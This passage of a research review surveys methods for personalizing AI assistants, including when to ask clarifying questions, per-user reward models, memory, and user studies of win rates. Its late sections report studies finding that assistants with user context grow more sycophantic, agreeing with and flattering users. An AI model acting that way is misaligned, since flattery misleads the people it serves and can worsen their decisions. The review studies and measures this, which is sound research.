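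If people answer wrongly one time in twenty, the question is worth only about $11, because the assistant sometimes books the layover for someone who will hate it. If they are wrong one time in ten, the question is worth nothing, because even after a "yes" the risk of a $250 loss slightly outweighs the likely gain. The assistant should then book the direct flight whatever the answer.

A question is equally worthless if every truthful answer leads to the same action. If the layover saved only $20, nobody in the example would want it, so asking would not improve this booking, however uncertain the assistant was about her tastes. An assistant that keeps asking until it is confident enough about the user, a common alternative, can waste questions on uncertainty that doesn't affect what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorisation alongside beliefs as something an answer can change,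 so an assistant that is sure of its choice may still have reason to ask before it spends someone's money.

If the assistant were overconfident and wrongly put the chance at 1% instead of 20%, it would value the question at $1.10 and probably never ask. An assistant with an overconfident prior therefore learns little from the choices it observes and also asks fewer of the questions that could correct that prior.

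Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The language model estimates how likely each possible user preference is, considers the possible answers to a question, and works out what it would do after each. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of easy guesses and diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it kept asking questions when it should have stopped and scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. The method is only as good as the model's probability estimates, which were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

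Their calculation counts only the current task, so it probably undervalues questions about lasting tastes. If Ana faces the same decision on ten trips a year, one answer could be worth up to $220 to her.

In other cases it is better to act first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose answering a question takes $2 worth of the traveller's effort and correcting a proposed itinerary takes $5 worth. If there is a 20% chance that she wants the layover, proposing the direct flight takes $1 worth of effort on average, which is less than the $2 for asking. This works only if the booking is still reversible and she knows about the alternative. If she sees only the direct flight, she can't tell the assistant that she would have accepted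 a night in an airport for $150.

In a test of household planning with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. Longer reasoning apparently doesn't lead a model to detect that it's missing information only the user has.

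### Experiments with models that ask

The idea of letting a language model interview its user goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 388 people each had about five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people wrote a description or labelled examples. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about specific cases it made up. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases.

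Asking people questions improved predictions in all three areas compared with knowing nothing about the person, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only on the made-up cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions in every area, though the bread study was too small to be sure of the difference. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less.

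Li and colleagues measured disagreement on their test cases by entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same yes-or-no answer and 1 bit when people split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77 to 23. Even a perfect interview would have added little on the many cases where people were close to unanimous.

GPT-4 was prompted to ask questions, but later researchers have trained models to do so. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues take a full profile of someone's taste in films and delete it piece by piece, starting with the most specific details. They then train a model to ask the question that would restore each deleted piece. The model learns to ask about genres before directors, which makes sense because one answer about genre is relevant to thousands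 of films. The study used simulated users to answer the questions.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the information its questions revealed. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user before writing its own description. Without asking anything, the model recovered about 14% of the missing details, roughly what one can guess from the rest of the picture. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% before training and 78.2% after. An untrained model therefore gains little from asking questions, because it asks about the wrong things.

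Training made the questions 22 to 37 words longer, which drew longer answers and accounted for some of the improvement. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

The trained model also helped real people. In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, they matched a reference image better with it than with the untrained model, with fewer questions and in less time. They could answer any question by looking at the image. Someone describing her own preferences has no such reference, and may find out what she wants only when she sees the options. One of Li and colleagues' participants, for example, wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one that ended in .edu.

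## Methods for fitting a language model to one user

Choice models suit flights, which a short list of attributes can describe, but no such list can describe text. If someone wants help writing to her landlord about a broken boiler, the possible drafts differ in length, tone, firmness and many other ways. An assistant needs a way to use her past choices, or things she has written, to judge drafts she has never seen.

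### Describing the user in the prompt

The simplest method adds text about the user to the language model's prompt. It requires no training, and even one remembered fact can help. The text may be a written profile or a set of stored memories, such as earlier requests, corrections and documents. A long history would crowd the prompt, so a retrieval system usually selects the relevant parts. It converts the current request and each stored item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks the items whose embeddings are closest to that of the request.

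Examples of a user's writing seem to help a model more than descriptions of the user's style. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a small model write in the style of particular users. They first gave it a description of each user's style, which another model had inferred from 15 samples, and then added retrieved samples of the user's writing. On all five writing tasks, adding the samples brought the output closer to what the user had written. For product reviews, overlap with the user's text rose from 0.165 to 0.259, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that gain may come from copied topic words rather than style.

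More text about a user can also make a reward model less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reward models became worse at picking the answer that suited the user when they were given ten items retrieved from the user's history of questions. The models had learned to score answers from the request alone, and old questions are only indirect evidence about a new one. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its level with no history, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from this particular answer.

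*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 8B had to predict which of two responses a chatbot user had preferred. The model was right 56.4% of the time with no information about the user and 58.5% with some of the user's past choices in the prompt. When it had to write a persona and a list of criteria based on those choices before predicting, accuracy rose to 62.2%.

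### Giving each user a set of weights

A prompt leaves it to the language model to decide how much each fact about the user should count. A reward model can make this explicit by including a term for the user:

r_u(x,y) = w_u · f(x,y)

Here f(x,y) is a short list of scores for response y to request x, and it is the same for every user. The list w_u contains a weight for each score, representing how much user u cares about it. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

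Suppose there are only two features, brevity and warmth. Priya weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom weights them 0.2 and 0.8. Both are considering three drafts of the letter about the boiler.

| Draft | Brevity | Warmth | Priya's reward | Tom's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two blunt lines | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B: short and friendly | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: long and sympathetic | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

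Priya ranks three drafts A, B, C, and Tom ranks them C, B, A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Priya would choose A over C 86% of the time and Tom would do so 14% of the time. A pooled reward model fitted to equal numbers of their comparisons would score A and C the same and B highest, so both users would get B, a decent draft but neither's favourite.

If a new user picks A over B, she gives up 2 points of warmth for 1 point of brevity, so she probably cares more than twice as much about a point of brevity as a point of warmth. The weights carry over to other requests, such as one for a recipe.

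In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn the features from a dataset in which several people judge the same pairs of responses, so nobody has to name them in advance. They arrange the judgements in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair, then use a standard technique from linear algebra to find a few patterns that reproduce most of it. (Recommender systems predict film ratings in much the same way.) These patterns give starting values for the features and weights, and further training adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Low-rank reward modelling (Bose and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorized form. "Low-rank" means that a few features are assumed to generate the whole table.

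The learned features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. In the boiler example, the features "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", with different weights, would predict every choice as well as brevity and warmth do separately. So an assistant can't necessarily show a user her weights and ask if they look right.

For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are estimated. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate them by showing the user 10 to 20 pairs of responses, always choosing the pair for which the current estimate is most uncertain, and asking which response is better. A penalty keeps the weights small when there are few answers. Before the first answer, all the weights are zero and every response gets the same score, so a pooled model would serve a brand-new user better. In tests with simulated users, the personal model overtook a standard reward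 model after five answers.

*Variational preference learning*, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more flexible than a weighted sum. An encoder network reads a few of the user's choices and produces a bell curve over possible values of z, a list of numbers that represents her tastes. The reward model then takes z as an input alongside the request and response. The encoder can process a new user's choices immediately, without any fitting. But training also penalises curves that differ from a standard one, so when there are few choices per user, the encoder may produce nearly the same curve for everybody. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*, and it makes the reward model effectively generic.

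Data on each user is usually sparse, in PRISM and elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two previous methods to address this. It represents each past choice as a bell curve and multiplies the curves to get an estimate for the user, with narrower curves counting for more. It then compares this estimate with a fixed set of preference styles learned from all users and gives more weight to the closer ones. Someone who has made few choices can thus benefit from what other users have in common. Lee and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than earlier personalized reward models on three datasets.

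However, the width of the combined curve depends only on the widths of the individual curves, not on whether they agree. Five contradictory choices can produce as confident an estimate as five consistent ones. The contradiction shows up only indirectly, when the estimate falls between several styles and the weights spread out.

### Reward models that learn from examples in use

The weight a person gives each quality of a response also changes with the situation. Someone may want brief answers while driving and long ones at home. P-GenRM, a reward model from Alibaba, generates new criteria for each request. Its input is the request, the candidate responses, three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It outputs a short persona, a list of weighted criteria and a score for each response. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the criteria gave 10 points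 to creativity and none to philosophical engagement. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, philosophical engagement got 15.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained P-GenRM first on example evaluations written with the help of a stronger model, then by rewarding it for picking the response that the user had chosen. A persona inferred from three choices is unreliable, so P-GenRM can also generate several sets of criteria and average the resulting scores. It also sorts users into 50 groups, called prototypes, and scores the responses again using the histories of similar users from the same group. The average based on the user's own history and the average based on similar users count equally, regardless of how much evidence there is about the user.

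In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), a reward model instead reads up to 16 example comparisons and outputs two numbers for each response, a score and a measure of confidence. The difference between the scores gives the probability μ that the first response is better, as in Bradley-Terry. The confidence values determine τ, which acts as a count of imaginary observations. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 5, the estimate is as firm as one based on four votes for the first response and one against. If τ is 50, it is as firm as one based on 40 votes for and 10 against.

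Training pulls this belief toward complete ignorance, and the pull weakens as the number of examples, N, increases. For a pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the probability of the preferred one is

μ = (N + λ) / (N + 2λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ at 1, the highest value tested, this is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after sixteen. The formula resembles shrinkage, but toward a coin toss rather than the typical person's preference. Hong and colleagues suggest that synthetic personas or votes by several preference models could supply a more informative starting point.

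Accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples. The method assumes that all the examples reflect one criterion, but a real user might pick one response for its brevity and the next for its warmth.

### A generic model with a small correction

Nearly all these designs rely on a generic model for most of the work. The factorized form shows this most clearly. If w̄ is the average user's weights and d_u is the difference between user u's weights and the average, then

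r_u(x,y) = w̄ · f(x,y) + d_u · f(x,y)

The first term is a generic reward, and the second is a personal correction. Priya and Tom's weights average 0.5 for each feature, so the generic rewards for drafts A, B and C are 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Priya's correction adds 0.9 to A, doesn't change B and subtracts 0.9 from C. Her highest-scoring draft is therefore A, with 2.4, instead of B, although most of A's total comes from the generic reward.

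Developers can also train an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, on one person's data while the shared network stays fixed. Zhang and He build their user-specific reward models this way. The table shows what the shared and user-specific parts do in each design.

| Design | Shared by everyone | Specific to one user | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or memories in the prompt | The whole language model | A few lines or pages of text | One fact or more |
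| Factorized reward | The features | A short list of weights | 10–20 comparisons |
| Variational preference learning | The encoder and reward model | A curve over possible tastes | A few comparisons |
| P-GenRM | The model and 50 prototypes | A persona and weighted criteria | 3 past choices |
| Bayesian steerable reward model | The model | Comparisons in the prompt | 1–16 comparisons |
| Adapter for each user | A network with 1.5 billion parameters | The adapter and a small scoring network | A long writing history |

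The division between shared features and individual weights explains why some methods can fit a user from three choices, when training a reward model from scratch normally takes thousands. It also limits what they can learn. If the shared features contain nothing about humour, for example, no set of weights can represent a user who cares mainly about jokes. A user whose tastes few people in the training data shared may therefore be hard to fit, however many questions she answers.

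### How often personalized reward models are right

Researchers usually test these models on choices people have already made. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the user's preferred response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Ryan and colleagues kept only users and requests that seemed suitable for personalization. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and all results use the same 8-billion-parameter base model. PAL is another method that represents each user as a mixture of prototypes.

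| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no user information | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Generic reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The generic reward model, trained on the pooled choices of the same population, beat two personalized methods by 5 to 10 points. A rival team ran these tests, so the two methods might do better if their inventors ran them. P-GenRM, however, beat the generic model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, its lead on Chatbot Arena was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance because the test had 131 users.

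P-GenRM also needs several of a user's past choices to outperform the generic model. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice per user and 64.6% with two, both below the generic model's 67.2%. It reached 72.7% with three and did not improve with a fourth. Using the generic model until three choices were available would have avoided the early losses on this dataset. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar users, without the person's own, it scored 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, no better than the generic model.

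*Personalized RewardBench*, a different test with a similar name, contains 2,830 questions that people posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each comes with a list of what the person wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to satisfy the list and another meant not to. Human raters gave the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs and the second kind about 1.5, but rated both highly for general quality.

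The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Ma and colleagues withheld the user's history by default, so the scores mostly measure how well a generic idea of a good answer predicts what one person wants. A model that recognised the right answer in half the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 75%. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' success to overlap between personal and common wishes. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible to include.

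Some of the accuracy may have other causes. The raters found the unsuitable answers slightly less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the suitable ones), and a simple classifier that considered only style could pick the right answer up to 65% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash received the person's list of wants, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The difficulty is therefore in finding out a person's preferences rather than in applying them to these answers.

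Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model with and without a user's history, and compared them in each subject area. The history improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The benchmark has just one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from repeated choices.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better responses. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to each select the best of 16 responses, then had another language model check the selections against the users' lists. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of its selections was only 0.26, and the least accurate model made the second-best selections. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor of practical performance, mainly because two earlier benchmarks predicted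 it even less well, but six models are too few to provide strong evidence for or against that claim.

### Comparing a response with the user's own writing

A person's old documents show what she wrote, but not which of two responses she would prefer. Zhang and He used such documents from LaMP-4, a dataset of news headlines by known authors. For the 30 authors with the longest histories, they had a language model generate 30 candidate headlines per article and compared ways of choosing the best one.

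They measured quality by ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a candidate shares with the author's real headline. The user-specific reward model predicts this overlap, y, from a candidate headline. It outputs an estimate μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

If an example is hard to predict, the model can raise σ², which reduces the influence of that error on μ but makes the first term larger. The reward models had been nearly useless for a fifth of the authors with ordinary squared error, but the new formula eliminated these failures.

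A randomly chosen headline had an average overlap of 0.155. The trained reward models raised this to 0.179, a gain of 15.5%. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same 0.179 as a gain of 39.3%, because it uses a lower random baseline. A small language model, given a description of the author, compared headlines two at a time in a knockout tournament and reached only 0.157. Its choices agreed with the ROUGE ranking 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The trained models needed a lot of data, and with a tenth of each author's history they lost almost all of their advantage over random choice.

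This comparison favours the trained models, because they had learned to predict ROUGE and the tournament judge had not. A separate check suggests that prompted judges do capture some information about the headlines' authors. When a stronger language model scored 30 headlines including the real one, it placed the real one in its top five 34.7% of the time, about twice the chance rate. However, its scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10.

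Word overlap is a weak proxy for preference. Suppose the author's headline is "City council approves new bike lanes". "City council rejects new bike lanes" shares five of its six words but reports the opposite, while "Council backs plan for cycle paths" is accurate but shares only one. ROUGE also compares the output only with the author's headline, although she might have been happy with dozens of others. Someone who asks an assistant for a headline may also want a better one than she would have written herself.

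## What users gain from personalized responses

Reward scores and word overlap only estimate what users would think of a response. A more direct test is to show them a personalized response and a generic one and ask which they prefer.

### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers usually report a *win rate*, the percentage of comparisons in which people choose the personalized response. Choosing at random would give 50%. A win rate of 67% could mean that people clearly preferred the personalized response in only a third of comparisons and chose at random in the rest because they had no preference.

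The win rate also depends on which generic response the personalized one is compared with. Tuning a model on many people's judgements usually improves its answers even for users it knows nothing about. If researchers compare a tuned, personalized model with an untuned one, they measure the effects of tuning and personalization together. A better baseline has the same training but no information about the user. A stricter test would also include responses tailored to somebody else. If a user liked those as much as the responses tailored to her, the fit with her own preferences couldn't explain the gain over the baseline.

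Ideally, the person a response is written for should judge it. A stranger can tell whether the response is clear, but may not know whether it suits that person. Many researchers use language models as judges because they are cheap. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it rank the conversations that the participant had held with four models. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% for the participant's own scores. When GPT-4o also held the conversations as a simulated user, the figure fell to 32%. In that setting, it ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, although the order was random. Averaged over everyone, the simulated users still ranked the models in nearly the same order as real people did. They could therefore help a developer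 choose the most popular model, but not identify which users prefer a different one.

### Win rates with real users

Two small studies in which people judged responses for themselves had encouraging results. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their factorized reward model, which gives each user a short list of weights, on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices were used to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it adapted to them. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

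Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), trained a small model to infer a person's preferences from a few labelled comparisons in its prompt. They generated over a million comparisons by simulated users for training, then tested the model with 50 real people and 11 questions. The participants preferred its responses to the base model's 68% of the time. They preferred its responses 72% of the time when the base model had also received ordinary training on a varied set of responses.

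It is unclear how much of this came from personalization. When simulated users judged the responses, a version with no information about the user beat the base model 72% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the personalized versions. The version without user information appears to have had the same kind of preference tuning as the others. The human study had no such baseline, so some of its 68% probably reflects answers that were better for everyone.

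*PRISM-X* did include one. Its 530 participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. The models were the original Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled and individually adapted versions described earlier, and an untuned Llama model (8 or 70 billion parameters) with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants saw all four models' replies to their opening message and picked the best. The last three win rates in the table are converted from the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for these choices. For example, odds of 1.46 to 1 correspond to a win rate of 59%.

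| Personalized model | Generic baseline | People | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with factorized reward | GPT-4o | 28 | 67% |
| FSPO | Small base model | 50 | 68% |
| FSPO | Base model trained on varied responses | 50 | 72% |
| Llama tuned and adapted to the individual | Original Llama | 530 | 59% |
| Llama tuned and adapted to the individual | Llama tuned on everyone's judgements | 530 | 53% |
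| Llama with the user's description in the prompt | Original Llama | 530 | 44% |

Most of the advantage over the original model therefore came from tuning on other people's judgements as well as the participant's own. The remaining 53% win rate is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance. Participants also stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, though nobody had to pay. They said they would pay $0.33 more for the pooled model than for the original, and $0.43 more for the individually adapted one, so individual adaptation was worth about ten cents a week to them.

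The individually adapted model had little data on each person to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalized, since people who want different things tend to ask different questions. If most users who ask about religion prefer a certain kind of answer, a model can learn to give it without any information about the individual user.

### Length, style and content

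The model with a description of the participant in its prompt did worse than the original model, which had no description, and the main reason seems to be that its replies were shorter. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the original model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 1.57. At that rate, the 44-character difference alone would reduce the odds to 0.82 times the original model's, and the actual figure was 0.80. So the description may have hurt the model mainly by shortening its replies. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small open models with unoptimised prompts, and that this kind of personalization probably works better in leading commercial systems.

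Length also helped the two tuned models, whose first replies averaged about 355 characters. By the same calculation, length alone would raise their odds to about 1.25 times the original model's. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individually adapted one. After adjustment for length, the individually adapted model kept a clear advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. This is some evidence that participants valued the individual adaptation for more than the extra text.

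Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score each conversation on several traits from 1 to 10. Tuned models scored 0.46 points higher on specificity, meaning that they gave more concrete advice and fewer platitudes. They were also more *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter and agree, by 0.50 points, and acted more like a friend by 0.63. Participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose with all three traits. Multiplying each trait's increase by its association with the ratings gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for friendliness. These are only associations, but they suggest that better content mattered more than flattery, and that both raise a model's win rate.

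Participants were also poor at telling which models had information about them. When they picked the reply that felt most personalized, they chose their favourite reply 79% of the time. They ranked the pooled model, which had no information about them, as more personalized than the model with their description in its prompt. A user's impression that an assistant understands her may therefore mostly reflect how much she likes its answers.

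### What happens to remembered facts

Commercial assistants generally personalize by adding remembered facts to the prompt. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divide this into three stages: inferring facts from a user's earlier conversations, selecting those relevant to a new request, and using them in a response. They took 550 conversations by 50 real users from existing datasets and paid three annotators to judge the results of each stage. The annotators were not the users themselves, so they had to guess what would suit each user.

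At the first stage, annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the facts that a model inferred from real conversations, compared with facts from the synthetic conversations researchers often use for testing. In 54% of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken details of a task for facts about the user. For example, after a request for a fictional cover letter, it recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. An assistant that remembers this error could give the user bad career advice for months.

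Many of these mistakes are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag doubtful facts and sent the flagged facts back to the model for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

In the second stage, annotators and five language models decided which facts should affect the answer to a prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. The researchers had already used a model to remove user-prompt pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant facts, so the share is probably even lower in everyday use. The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did (average kappa 0.60 against 0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. Having several models vote would therefore not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistake.

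Finally, each model wrote a personalized response using only facts that most annotators had marked as relevant, so errors at the earlier stages can't explain the results. Annotators compared each personalized response with a generic one on a five-point scale. They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses equal to or worse than the generic ones. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above the neutral point, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it.

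As judges, all five models scored the personalized responses higher than people did. Several open models favoured responses that mentioned a fact about the user outright, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but people on average hardly cared whether a response did this. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own responses also tended to reward it most as judges. The result is tentative because it covers only five models, but it suggests that a developer who relies on a model's judgement may end up with an assistant that constantly mentions what it remembers about the user.

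The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33, which is unsurprising when people judge on a stranger's behalf. A user might love a detail that means nothing to an annotator. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users judged for themselves, with 87 participants making about 1,000 comparisons between responses that drew on their own memories and responses that didn't. The memories brought no consistent improvement, and participants sometimes strongly preferred the response without them. Automatic judges again chose the memory-based responses much more often than the participants did. The weak results in *Re-Centering Humans* are therefore probably not due only to using strangers as judges.

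Irrelevant facts about the user can also make a response worse, as when an assistant mentions her divorce after she asks how long to boil an egg. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalization, cites earlier research showing that unnecessary personal references make a response harder to process and more intrusive.

Users also care how an assistant learns about them. *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of different methods from 0 to 100. Methods that use what people deliberately tell a system, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants considered chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

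### Five days of relationship advice

The benefits of personalization might take longer to appear than a single comparison allows. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life, personality and circumstances.

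Participants in the memory and questionnaire groups rated their chatbots 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher, respectively, than the control group did for knowing them and tailoring responses to them. But they did not find the chatbots more useful, competent or appropriate, or feel closer to them, than the control group did. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed these increases to personalization.

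Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from the advice and how much from spending a week thinking about relationships. Participants also gave their ratings right after each conversation, usually before they could know whether the advice worked.

After the first session, participants in both personalized groups rated their likelihood of following the advice 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations lower than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone before they have built a rapport may come across as presumptuous. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalize, which may have changed their advice. Willingness to follow advice rose in all groups over the week, and faster in the questionnaire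 group than in the control group.

The chatbot's memory may have changed some of the participants' behaviour without their noticing. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster in the memory group, although that group didn't report sharing more than the other participants did. In a task at the end of the week, the memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for multiple comparisons, so they may be due to chance. The groups did not differ in how creepy they found the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information.

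The week also seems to have made participants in the control and memory groups less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. The questionnaire group showed no such decline for friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that recalls earlier conversations is easier to treat as a substitute for a friend. They cite an earlier trial in which access to past chats made people more likely to see an AI system as a friend rather than a tool, although it did not make the system more likeable.

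Personalization may have added little usefulness because the conversations were already personal. Someone who spends 20 minutes describing a quarrel with her sister gives even a chatbot without memory most of the relevant information. Knowing her hobbies, or what she said about a colleague in an earlier conversation, may not change the advice much. Memory helps more when the user would otherwise have to repeat herself or wouldn't think to mention something important.

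### Flattery from an assistant that knows its user

Information about a user can also make a model less likely to disagree with her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of AI interactions from 38 people and used them as context for several models. They distinguish *agreement sycophancy* (being overly affirmative) from *perspective sycophancy* (reflecting the user's viewpoint).

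Agreement sycophancy tended to increase when models had context about the user, most of all with a memory profile. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context that didn't come from the user, so knowledge of the person can't be the only cause. Perspective sycophancy increased only when a model could accurately infer the user's views from the context.

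Users sometimes want an assistant to reflect their views. For example, a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas doesn't want arguments for eating meat. But if she asks whether her argument for vegetarianism is sound, an assistant that has learned her views may praise it even if it is bad. The same accurate information about her can improve the first answer and make the second worse.

Asking users which response they prefer is a poor way to detect this problem, because people often like being agreed with. *PRISM-X* shows that tuning models on these preferences can make the problem worse, since both of its tuned models became more sycophantic. In the conversations with real participants, a more flattering message from either side predicted a more flattering reply from the other. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in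 conflicts. A user might therefore rate such advice highly and still be worse off for following it.

### Which tasks leave room for improvement

Personalization can help only if people want different answers to the same request and the request doesn't show which answer a particular person wants. Singh and colleagues chose test questions of this kind, such as requests for recommendations, and avoided political ones. In one of their examples, someone asks how to learn to cook a delicious meal. A video, a recipe book and a cooking class are all sensible suggestions, and the best choice depends on the person's time, money and habits.

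The emotional weight of a topic seems to matter less. In *PRISM-X*, the tuned models had a similar advantage whether participants talked about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing or a topic of their choice. However, all four types of conversation were open-ended, with no correct answer.

Personalization can make responses worse when a question has a correct answer. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge how well a response fits the user's profile, scored out of 10, and how well it completes the task compared with a reference answer. Their method, PPOpt, infers a profile from the user's past conversations and uses it to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the assistant. The table compares PPOpt with other ways of adding personal information.

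| Method | Personalization | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5.41 | 8.48 |
| Adding the user's history | 6.94 | 7.89 |
| Rewriting the prompt to fit a persona | 6.22 | 7.42 |
| Adding examples of the user's preferences | 6.86 | 7.94 |
| Guiding the prompt with a controller | 6.67 | 7.94 |
| PPOpt | 7.20 | 8.26 |

PPOpt raised personalization by 1.79 points and lowered task completion by 0.22. The other methods raised personalization less, by 0.81 to 1.53 points, and lowered task completion more, by 0.54 to 1.06. On a separate set of real interactions, PPOpt raised personalization by 1.6 to 1.9 points and lowered task completion by at most 0.1.

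The losses in task score are more convincing than the gains in personalization because the task score is measured against a reference answer. A judge that sees the user's profile may reward a response for echoing that profile, as the judges in *Re-Centering Humans* did, even if the user wouldn't care. No users judged these responses, so it is unknown whether they would accept a slightly worse answer that fits their profile better.

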